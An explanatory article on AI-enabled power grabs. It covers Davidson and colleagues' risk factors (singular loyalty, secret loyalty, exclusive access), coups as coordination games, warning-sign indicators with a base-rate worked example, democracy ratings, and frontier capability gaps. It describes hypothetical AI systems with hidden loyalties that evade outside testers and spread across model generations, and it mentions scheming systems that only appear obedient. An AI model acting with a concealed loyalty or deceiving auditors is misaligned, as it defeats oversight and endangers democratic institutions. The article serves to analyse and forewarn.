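# Warning signs of AI-enabled power grabs and what individuals can do to help prevent them

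## What an AI-enabled power grab is and why it would need fewer people

In an AI-enabled power grab, one person or a small group illegitimately seizes or entrenches power by using artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that would otherwise take many willing people. The target may be a state or another major institution, such as a large company. Heads of state, senior military officers and the executives of frontier AI companies (those building models that are among the most capable so far) are best placed to attempt one.

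The most detailed account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Few people work on the subject. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the wider problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions a few dozen people. These people reason mostly from ordinary coups and from democracies that decayed.

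### Coups, backsliding and concentration

A coup is an illegal and usually sudden seizure of control over a state. In a military coup, officers send troops to take key buildings, intimidate anyone likely to resist and announce that they now govern. Davidson and colleagues report over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

Backsliding is slower. A leader who came to office lawfully removes the checks on that office one at a time, for instance by filling the courts with supporters or suing critical newspapers. If the leader goes on to overturn the other branches of the state, that is a self-coup, sometimes called an executive coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson, the Forethought report's lead author, gives Venezuela as the clearest case of backsliding. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers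 considered it authoritarian, but it is hard to name the day it changed.

Power concentration is a broader term for a few people making most of the important decisions, whether or not anyone broke a rule to get there. A company that earned a large share of the world's income by selling AI labour would concentrate power without a coup. Conversely, a successful coup in one country would still leave other governments in place.

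An AI-enabled power grab differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for ends no human gave them. In a power grab, people instigate the seizure and the AI does what they want. A single event can involve both. A president might stage a coup with systems that only appear obedient and later lose power to them, or a scheming system might encourage an ambitious leader to attempt one. Davidson thinks leaders who seek power will mostly do so for ordinary human reasons.

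### What makes a gain in power illegitimate

Winning an election or outselling a competitor also increases someone's power, so a definition based on legitimacy needs a test for what counts as legitimate. The obvious test is whether someone broke the law, but that does not settle every case.

Suppose an American president orders that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief, with only nominal legal safeguards. Filan said in the AXRP interview that lawyers could defend the order, since the president is the commander-in-chief and a prominent doctrine, the unitary executive theory, gives the president sole control of the executive branch. Davidson answered that the Constitution's design clearly limits the president's hold over the armed forces. But its drafters did not foresee a robot army, and he was not confident that the text forbids one. People can disagree about this order in good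 faith, depending on whether they go by the letter of the law or its purpose.

Backsliding is also hard to identify, because each step may be lawful even if the combined effect is harmful. 80,000 Hours calls the line between backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political". Motives do not help much either, because people who take power often believe they are preventing something worse, and some measures serve good and bad ends equally well. A government that pulls all frontier AI development into one national project might be guarding against theft and accidents or preparing to escape limits on its power, and for some time the two would look the same.

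A more useful test is whether people outside the group can still find out what it is doing, object to it, and reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the effects of concentrated power depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. On this view, concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail, which the argument about human cooperation is meant to explain.

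### The argument from human cooperation

Every ruler needs soldiers to turn up, officials to process orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, stall, resign or tell a journalist. So even a dictator has to bargain with them by sharing the proceeds, offering an ideology they can believe in, and not giving orders that too many of them would disobey.

If AI only helps these people do their jobs, the check remains, because an army whose soldiers use AI still depends on soldiers who can refuse orders. Davidson describes how this changes sharply once AI and robots can replace them altogether. A leader has to earn human subordinates' loyalty and can lose it, but whoever trains and configures an AI system decides whose orders it follows. A leader with enough AI systems that follow their orders no longer needs to persuade anybody. The check is also gone after the coup,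 because strikes do not hurt a ruler whose economy runs without the strikers, and the ruler can replace even the allies who helped in it.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how large an AI workforce could be. They use a forecast that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030, and estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched people for each unit of computation, the company could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion human workers, who would not need sleep. The range is enormous and the estimate depends entirely on that assumption, but even 1 million exceeds the staff of most governments' ministries and the 130,000 people employed at the peak of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

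Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the complete argument depended on capabilities far beyond those of the time, including robots that could stand in for soldiers. Democratic backsliding requires less advanced technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found that design choices such as pooling large amounts of personal data, relying too heavily on automation and leaving gaps in oversight can further authoritarian practices under any type of regime. These features did not depend on especially accurate or advanced AI. A head of state can therefore use AI to watch opponents more closely, or to enforce the law selectively against them, without the more advanced technology.

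### How few people a coup already takes

Some coups have needed very few participants. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the early 1960s, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These are extreme cases, picked because they worked, and French troops reinstated M'Ba within days. Mature democracies almost never have military coups. Still, ten people cannot defeat an army, so the Ghana coup must have succeeded for some reason other than numbers.

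On AXRP, Davidson retells an explanation from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Few officers want to fight fellow soldiers, and all of them want to end up on the winning side. As long as they all expect the government to survive, even those who despise it obey, and their obedience keeps it in power. If they all come to expect the plotters to win, obeying the plotters becomes the safe choice, and their obedience puts the plotters in power. Both situations are stable, so the plotters have to move the army from the first to the second.

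This explains why plotters try to seize the radio station. They broadcast a claim of victory modest enough to be believed and hold a few buildings to make it look true. Everyone else's silence then seems to confirm it. Plotters may also gather the senior commanders, tell them that they have all already agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as consent. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the army privately opposes it, because the opponents have no safe way to find out that they are the majority.

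Singh's account implies that a plotter would need less automation. In Davidson's example, it is enough for 10% of a military's AI systems to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90% default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. A plotter could also use AI to shape officers' expectations directly. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at the same time that the coup had already succeeded.

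The small coups also show that the most important human check is the cooperation of people outside the plot. Plotters have seldom lacked people to storm the palace, but they needed thousands of bystanders not to resist and then the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after discontent spread through the country. A regime that could automate the work of discontented people would not face that pressure.

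### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues name three conditions that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law and other authorities. The danger comes mainly from heads of state, who already have the standing to demand such loyalty. A leader can get these systems adopted without deception by citing a war or an emergency, arguing that soldiers have always followed orders, and overriding public objections. It is also hard to specify what a military system should do instead when a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

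An AI system with a secret loyalty is disposed to serve someone other than the people it appears to serve. An executive at an AI company is the person most likely to be responsible, because the loyalty has to be added during development. One compromised generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next, until the government and the armed forces are using models that have it. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but the examples available in 2025 were basic and easy to detect.

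Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities far beyond those available to everyone else. Unlike both kinds of loyalty, it doesn't require anyone else to adopt the systems. A handful of executives or officials could divert a small part of a project's computing power to political strategy, hacking or weapons design.

These conditions reinforce one another. An executive who has replaced the research staff with singularly loyal AI can build a secret loyalty into a system without anyone else seeing. If the same executive also has exclusive access to the best models, outside auditors must search for that loyalty with weaker tools. A head of state with exclusive access can ask those models how to get singularly loyal systems past the legislature. Secretly loyal AI advisers can also protect a company's lead. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a government abandons its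 plan to block a merger of AI companies after reading economic forecasts from systems that secretly favour one of the companies.

Davidson and colleagues combine all of this in a hypothetical scenario. In 2030 the US government gathers frontier AI development into one project and gives its director wide authority. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he consults an AI adviser that no one else can use. On its advice, he has every new system built with a hidden loyalty to him. Outside testers find nothing, and the military adopts drones, tanks and communication networks that share this loyalty. When the president moves to escalate a conflict abroad, the director has robots surround the White House. He never has to ask another person to join a coup, because the researchers, the last people who could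 have refused, lost their jobs before the plot began.

### How likely it is

In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. He put the risk of a coup without AI at around 2%, based on existing political trends. He gave no figure for the next five years, but said there was a risk only because AI might soon automate AI research itself and so progress very rapidly.

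These figures are Davidson's own judgements, not the output of a model. They differ mostly because he expects fast progress, but also because he thinks that American law barely constrains AI companies and that the other branches of government were constraining the president poorly. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, but he expects the risk to appear and be settled within about four years, possibly with no election in between. He said he would be very surprised if anyone were already planning a coup. He finds it more plausible that somebody would take a series of steps towards more control, each with its own justification.

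The closest later forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public from May and June 2026. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on a standard index, and the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would join them. This supports the view that informed people expect rapid AI progress to harm democracies. It does not confirm Davidson's 10%, because the question covers eight countries at once and counts any slide into authoritarianism, whether or not it came through an AI-enabled coup.

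### Whether power stays distributed by default

80,000 Hours sets out the case that AI-enabled power grabs won't happen even if nobody makes a special effort to prevent them. If automated AI research brings only modest gains, no developer will hold a large lead for long, and competition will keep making strong models available to everyone. Voters, courts, the press and most powerful people stand to lose from a power grab, and they will resist if they can see it coming. Leaders may also distrust their own AI, since a system that could seize a country for them might keep control itself.

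Davidson accepts that close competition lowers the risk, because a secret loyalty is harder to hide from equally capable rivals and a plotter might need accomplices in several companies. But he expects the cost of development, which he estimated was tripling each year, to drive most competitors out, and he thinks automated research could turn a three-month lead into a very large one. Governments can also restrict access by order. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The reply about institutions is mostly that they act slowly, since courts and elections work over years.

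Filan pressed the point about distrust on AXRP. He argued that an executive who hides a loyalty in a model learns that models can hide loyalties, and that even a one-in-twenty chance that the model has aims of its own should frighten someone whose life is already comfortable. Davidson replied that a model able to deceive is not necessarily inclined to, and that companies will be deploying models they consider safe enough anyway. He conceded that a plotter would have to deploy the systems faster and further than a cautious company would, so someone really worried about misalignment would hesitate. He also named practical obstacles to a company coup. Hundreds of different military systems would all have to stay under hidden control, and a test invented five years later might expose an old model if somebody had kept its files.

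These doubts apply most to the secret route through a company, and much less to a head of state who demands openly loyal AI systems, because that plan doesn't depend on secrecy or a lead over rivals. Even if a hundred companies sold equally good AI, the government would still choose which systems its ministries and army use, and whose orders those systems follow.

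## How to judge whether a warning sign means anything

An executive who secretly builds a loyalty into a company's AI models would leave different traces from a president who openly demands obedient AI systems. Noticing either in time requires indicators, which are observable changes that should alter our estimate of the chance of a power grab. No AI-enabled coup has happened yet, so nobody can check a list of indicators against past cases. But we can still work out what would make an indicator informative and see how well similar indicators have worked in ordinary politics.

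### Davidson's list

In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the host Gus Docker asked Davidson what people could measure or track. Davidson said he did not have "an amazing answer" and offered the entries below as things that came to mind, without ranking them. The right-hand column groups them by how close each one is to an actual attempt.

| Indicator | What Davidson would look at | Kind of sign |
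|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps | The distance between the top AI companies, and between them and open-source models | Background condition |
| Sharing of capabilities | Whether companies share their capabilities with the public, or at least with several trusted institutions, such as political parties and parts of government | Background condition; a preparatory step if a company withdraws access |
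| Economic concentration | The revenue and net worth of particular AI companies | Background condition |
| Automation of government and the military | How much of their work AI systems do | Background condition |
| Guardrails | How well those systems resist breaking the law or helping someone seek power illegitimately | Preparatory step, if someone weakens them |
| Transparency | Whether the public, the courts or Congress can see how companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities | Preparatory step, if someone closes off the view |
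| Democratic health | Free and fair elections, civil society, press freedom | Background condition |
| Censorship and surveillance | How far the government restricts speech and monitors people | Preparatory step, if either expands |

Background conditions, such as an army's heavy use of AI, make a power grab easier for whoever might later try one, and they can last for decades without anybody trying. Preparatory steps are actions that would help with a power grab, though there may be an innocent reason for them. An example is an order to remove the rule that an army's AI systems must refuse unlawful commands.

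The list has no signs of an attempt under way. Judging from ordinary coups, these would be armed units or robots around government buildings, an announcement that the commanders have already agreed, or military systems that stop responding to the people who normally command them. Such signs are hard to misread, but there may be only hours left to respond once they appear.

Davidson's example for transparency is AI that can design powerful weapons. He worries equally about companies and a small group in the executive branch using it in secret. He says courts and legislators should see the details, even if the public doesn't. As AI companies sign contracts with military suppliers, he would ask whether any oversight process would catch someone making the resulting weapons loyal to themselves.

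Earlier in the same interview, he said the most important thing to watch is probably how good AI is at AI research. That skill could bring on all the other dangerous capabilities quite suddenly.

### What makes an indicator useful

A good warning sign is visible to outsiders, appears early enough for them to act, is hard for the people under observation to fake, and is rare when no power grab is coming.

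None of Davidson's warning signs has all four qualities. Outsiders can see a company's revenue in its accounts, and it is hard to fake for long, but revenue also rises at any company whose products sell well. The gap between the best models is harder to see, because a company may use a model internally without releasing it. Guardrails in a military system would be very informative, but the system may be classified. A company can also easily publish an admirable policy on guardrails, whatever it intends. Letting outside auditors examine how it trained its models takes more effort and is harder to fake.

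These properties also conflict. An early sign usually has many innocent explanations, which can be ruled out only as an attempt gets closer. People who watch for early signs must therefore expect to be wrong often, and it helps to estimate how often they will be.

### A worked example

This invented example covers 1,000 country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. Somebody attempts a power grab in 1% of them, or 10 in total. That 1% is the base rate, which is how often attempts occur before taking any warning sign into account. A certain sign appears before 80% of the attempts and in 10% of the country-years without one.

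Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 years include an attempted power grab, and that a warning sign appears before 8 of those attempts but also in 99 of the 990 years without one. The sign then appears in 107 years, and an attempt follows in 8 of them, or about 7.5%. That is more than seven times the 1% risk in an average year, but more than nine in ten alarms are still false.

Statisticians write the same calculation with odds:

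odds after the sign = odds before × (share of attempts with the sign ÷ share of other years with the sign)

Here that is 1/99 × (0.80 ÷ 0.10) = 8/99, which is again about 7.5%.

The chance rises if a second sign of the same strength also appears and is independent of the first, meaning that in a year without an attempt, seeing one makes the other no more likely. The second sign would appear in 80% of the 8 years that lead to an attempt, or 6.4, and in 10% of the 99 false alarms, or 9.9. When both signs appear, the chance of an attempt is 6.4/16.3, or about 39%, much higher than with either sign alone.

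Real signs often share a cause. A war might lead a government to expand surveillance and buy autonomous weapons without planning a coup. If the second sign appeared in half of the 99 false alarms instead of a tenth, the two together would raise the chance only to about 11%. If they always appeared together, the second would add nothing. Rapid AI progress could similarly widen the capability gap, increase company revenue and speed up automation all at once, so these three signs on Davidson's list might amount to one piece of evidence.

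A warning sign is stronger evidence when it rarely appears in years without an attempt. A sign that appears before only 30% of attempts, but in just 1% of other years, raises the chance of an attempt from 1% to about 23%. It misses most attempts, but when it does appear, it is stronger evidence than the sign that precedes 80% of them. The absence of that more common sign is also evidence, lowering the chance from 1% to about 0.2%.

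All of these results depend on the base rate, which nobody knows for AI-enabled coups, so two people can agree about what they saw and still disagree about how alarmed to be. Davidson and colleagues count 200-odd successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If the world had about 150 countries on average in that period, the rate was roughly 2% per country per year. For mature democracies alone it is close to zero, so the base rate depends heavily on which countries one counts as comparable. It also depends on when the risk falls. If Davidson's 10% risk is spread evenly over 30 years, the original sign raises the chance in a given year to just under 3%. If the whole risk falls within four known years, the same sign raises it to about 17%.

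### How researchers measure democracy

Democratic health has been measured for longer than anything else on Davidson's list. Three organisations publish ratings of it using rather different methods.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects ratings from over 4,200 scholars and country experts on more than 600 attributes of democracy. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of elections, the freedoms around them, civil liberties, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States at 0.57 for 2025, down from 0.79 in 2023. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 in a single year. The largest drop was in legislative constraints on the president, from 0.86 to 0.61. Worldwide, the report counts 87 democracies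 and 92 autocracies, where 74% of people live. Forty-four countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

Outside analysts score each country for Freedom House, a research group in Washington. Expert advisers check the results, and the final score is settled by consensus with the staff. Its report *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates it Free. According to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026), that is the lowest American score since the 100-point scale began in 2002. Freedom House found that global freedom declined in 2025 for the 20th year in a row.

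Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who survey hundreds of their colleagues several times a year, mainly about the United States. According to its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the experts' average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 by April 2025, and was back up to 60 in July 2026. Asked to describe the American system, 55% of the experts chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks.

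All three ratings record a decline in 2025, but by different amounts. In the yearly scores collected in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026), V-Dem's index fell by 24% between 2024 and 2025, while Freedom House's fell by less than 4%. Scholars also draw different conclusions from the same events. In KIOS's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026), V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, says the country is already an "electoral autocracy", while Kurt Weyland of the University of Texas is increasingly confident that it can withstand the president's attempt to expand executive power. The three ratings are also not independent signs, because the raters all watch the same events and read much of the same news.

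A democracy rating also doesn't give the probability of a power grab. To use a fall in the rating as a warning, one would need to know how often such falls are followed by a power grab and how often they aren't. Nord and colleagues provide part of this evidence. They report that government censorship of the media has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, or 73%. This figure can't be used like the 80% in the worked example because V-Dem counts censorship as part of the decline, so it doesn't show that censorship comes first. Some declines also reverse. Ten of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic are recovering from an earlier decline, and five of those, including Poland and Brazil, began to recover before democracy broke down.

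### The dispute over expert judgement

Experts who read the same gloomy news might all give gloomier ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng examined this possibility using facts that need less interpretation, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. According to *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, they also looked at constraints on executives, media freedom and the protection of rights. Little and Meng considered two explanations for the mismatch with the expert ratings. The raters might be biased, or leaders might have moved to subtler methods that the simpler facts miss.

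V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested their data for growing pessimism and found none. They also argued that supposedly objective facts depend on judgement too, because somebody has to decide what counts as an election or an attack on the press. Freedom House attributed the difference to the wider range of things it measures. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues accepted that raters could share a bias in principle and proposed a way to map observable facts onto expert scores. Little and Meng responded in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to start a debate about methods, not to settle how global democracy had changed.

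The two explanations have opposite implications for someone looking for warning signs. If raters are biased, a falling index is partly a false alarm, but if leaders have become subtler, counting elections and arrests will miss the real decline. A guide from Democratic Erosion (2025) describes the same trade-off between subjective measures, which are more prone to bias, and objective ones, which can miss erosion that is hard to measure.

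The dispute concerned worldwide averages before 2025, so it has little bearing on the latest fall in the American score. An observer can partly avoid the problem in the American case by looking at the events behind the score. For example, Nord and colleagues point out that the president dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government, across at least 17 agencies. Whether he did so doesn't depend on a rater's mood, although deciding how much it matters still takes judgement.

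### How well forecasts have done

An index describes what has already happened. A forecaster commits to an event in advance, which lets others count the hits and false alarms.

Statistical models of coups look for conditions that tended to come before past coups, such as poverty or another recent coup, and use them to estimate each country's risk for the next month or year. Because coups are rare, the accuracy of these models is easy to overstate, and a reported figure means little unless readers know the mix of coup years and quiet years in the test. For example, a model might match the sign in the worked example, catching 80% of attempts and raising a false alarm in 10% of other years. If researchers test it on equal numbers of coup years and quiet years, eight of every nine alarms will be correct. In a world where only 1% of years bring an attempt, 99 of every 107 alarms from the same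 model will be false.

A forecasting record for democratic decline is still in progress. In December 2025 Bright Line Watch launched the US Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn prizes for accuracy. The index covers 37 specific events that could happen in 2025–2026, such as the White House directing agencies to target critics of the president. By August 2026, 11 had happened, four of them before the index opened. Five of the other seven were the events forecasters had rated most likely, and forecasters had given the remaining two chances of 13% and 7%.

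If the five highest forecasts count as alarms, the forecasters caught five of seven events, a hit rate of 71%, with no false alarms. This makes them look better than it should, because they could revise their estimates as news came in. The final false-alarm rate also won't be known until the period ends on 31 December.

The two misses had more to do with overlooking evidence than with predicting badly. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for Congress in January 2026, soon enough after leaving active duty to meet the criteria, but the forecasters kept giving the event a 7% chance. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, identified the filing, and FutureSearch also found the government contract that settled the other question. But the systems' wider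 search also turned up doubtful signs. On four other questions, one or both systems gave high probabilities because of past events that Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria.

Political scientists have tended to err towards alarm. Bright Line Watch found that their past forecasts were too pessimistic, and it now publishes adjusted forecasts alongside the raw ones. Experts also widely expected prominent Republicans to deny that the results of the November 2026 midterm elections were legitimate. Langfitt (2026) reported for NPR, in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, that this did not happen and that President Trump said he would accept the results.

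It is hard to say how much of this was a false alarm. Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt that the clear result made denial difficult. Steven Levitsky, a professor of government at Harvard, said the administration had tried many ways of tilting the election, and that lawyers and courts had stopped these attempts, helped by an opposition much more aware of the threat. If Levitsky is right, the warnings helped prevent what they predicted, yet a simple count of hits and misses would list them as misses. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the event, so the claim needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action worked.

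### Why AI makes forecasting harder

A statistical model of coup risk learns from past coups, all of which needed human cooperation. If AI removed that need, mature democracies might lose whatever has protected them so far while the model still rated their risk as very low. Evidence from democratic backsliding applies better to AI-enabled power grabs, because a leader who used AI for surveillance and censorship would be following a pattern that researchers have seen many times.

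Events may also move faster than the data. V-Dem published its ratings for 2025 in March 2026, so an event in January 2025 took 14 months to show up. Its experts reassess elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 vote. Asked about the next five years, Davidson said he could not rule out AI automating AI research within three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later, and a power grab the year after that. On that timeline, a yearly index would provide about one reading between steps.

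More frequent measures help somewhat. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) comes out quarterly, and its edition for July to October 2026 rated one area of American democracy stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern. The tracker would still be a poor way to detect a plot inside an AI company, because such a plot could leave elections and newspapers unaffected until its final stage.

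The people being watched can also hide the sign. A general who recruits a hundred officers for a coup has to trust all of them to keep quiet, but an executive with a secretly loyal AI model may not need to trust anyone. An executive who has read a public list of warning signs can also keep publishing policies and reassuring test results. A refusal to let outsiders check may therefore be the hardest sign to hide, because an honest company can open its training records to auditors, while a plotter would take a serious risk by doing so.

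Companies and governments often refuse inspections for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade or military secrets, so a single refusal is weak evidence. It becomes stronger evidence when the company has turned down an arrangement that would have protected its secrets, or when its competitors have accepted the same inspection. To guard against hindsight bias, an observer can write down beforehand exactly what would count as a refusal and by what date, as the Threat Index does, and estimate how many companies with nothing to hide would also refuse.

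## Signs that power is gathering in AI companies

To seize power with AI, a small group inside a company would need much better AI than everyone else has, so the most direct sign is the gap between the company's best model and the best models available to its rivals, the government and the public. Other signs are how many people the company still needs to build its next model, how much money and computing power it controls, and whether anyone can overrule its leaders. Companies publish some of this information, researchers estimate more of it, and California receives some in confidence.

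### How far ahead the leading companies are

Researchers often measure the gap between the best proprietary models and open-weight models, whose learned parameters (weights) anyone can download. Developers can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. If the gap is small, no company can keep a capability to itself for long.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

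A single measurement of the gap depends heavily on when models are released. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. Lags at launch are easier to compare, and Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Major open-weight releases have therefore long been about two to six months behind, and the gap in late 2026 is ordinary by that standard. It would be a real change if several major releases in a row were nine months or a year behind.

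The gap is wider in some skills than in others. *Open-weight models*, a listing by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at four months in May 2026, but the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used slightly older models and found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The cyber lag matters more here than the average. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which the plotters hack the robots and autonomous systems that an army already uses, without building any weapons of their own.

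The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in days stays the same. On Raschka's scale, the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. The leading models had taken roughly 93 days to gain that much. If automated research tripled the pace of progress, a 93-day lag would mean a gap of more than 90 points. Observers therefore need to track the difference in scores as well as the lag in days.

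Many people who can download an open model can't run it. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, the open model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, which makes this admission more credible. Open weights protect universities, large firms and other governments from depending on one supplier, but they protect ordinary citizens much less.

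The number of companies at the frontier depends on how far behind a company can be and still count. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. On that evidence, at least three companies are at the frontier. Including companies up to six months behind adds at least Moonshot and Amazon.

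High development costs are enough to explain why so few companies build leading AI models, but a fall in their number would still matter because fewer rivals could notice one company's plot to seize power. The American companies' nearest open-weight competitor is Chinese, so if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, open-weight models would lag roughly twice as far behind the leading models.

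### Models that companies keep for themselves

All these comparisons leave out internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or instead of releasing it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If, for example, a company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model took another three months to catch up, the company's staff would have been seven months ahead of people who rely on open weights.

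Outsiders have only limited evidence of the gap between what AI companies' internal models can do and what the public knows about them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in internet encryption while testing unreleased models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Private talks with the government had been going on since summer, according to VandeHei. The public therefore learned what these models could do months after a few insiders did. Outsiders can't calculate the delay more precisely because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

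Some delay in releasing a model is desirable, since the company should test it first. The delay becomes more suspicious if it keeps growing, or if the company stops releasing its best models without explaining what would have to change before it resumes.

Companies also release some models to selected outsiders first. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, to Project Glasswing, a programme that reportedly included about 50 companies and organisations. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 in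 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The innocent explanation is a good one, because defenders need time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. But the developer also decides which organisations are protected first, and those organisations could use the tool to look for flaws in other people's systems. Whether outsiders can learn about a restriction and get it changed helps to distinguish a precaution from a grab for control. In Anthropic's case, Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that no contract should stop participants from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic then loosened the secrecy rules so that participants could share findings more widely, Gizmodo reported.

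Z.ai's restriction ended quickly. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. Later that month, Epoch AI found that the model could use published Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Wider access ended a few people's advantage but also gave many people a dangerous tool, so not every restriction is a warning sign.

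It is even harder to see who may use the strongest model inside a company. Davidson and colleagues expect that a chief executive or official who wanted exclusive access would cite security or productivity. An honest company would give the same reasons, so they reveal little. Better evidence would be whether safety researchers and security staff can use the model too, whether the company logs its executives' requests, and whether anyone independent of those executives reads the logs. Davidson and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop senior executives as well as thieves. Exempting a company's leaders from rules that bind everyone else would be a much stronger warning sign than keeping a new model private for an extra month.

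### What the cryptography findings show about restriction

Anthropic has handled two sets of cryptographic discoveries in opposite ways. In July 2026 it published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

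The weaknesses announced in December concern encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken this encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Secrecy protects the public here, because publishing the methods would also give them to criminals and hostile governments. Organisations can protect themselves without knowing the details by switching to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has publicly urged them to switch. Some officials fear that China could steal the research from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

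For now, a few people know where much of the world's encryption is weak. If they turned that knowledge into a working attack, they could read opponents' messages or impersonate trusted institutions. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner. Organisations that take longer would still be exposed to such an attack after the two companies had protected themselves.

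The government's role in this is also mostly secret. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), says the companies' joint statement appears to confirm that Anthropic and OpenAI are still testing encryption. The two companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

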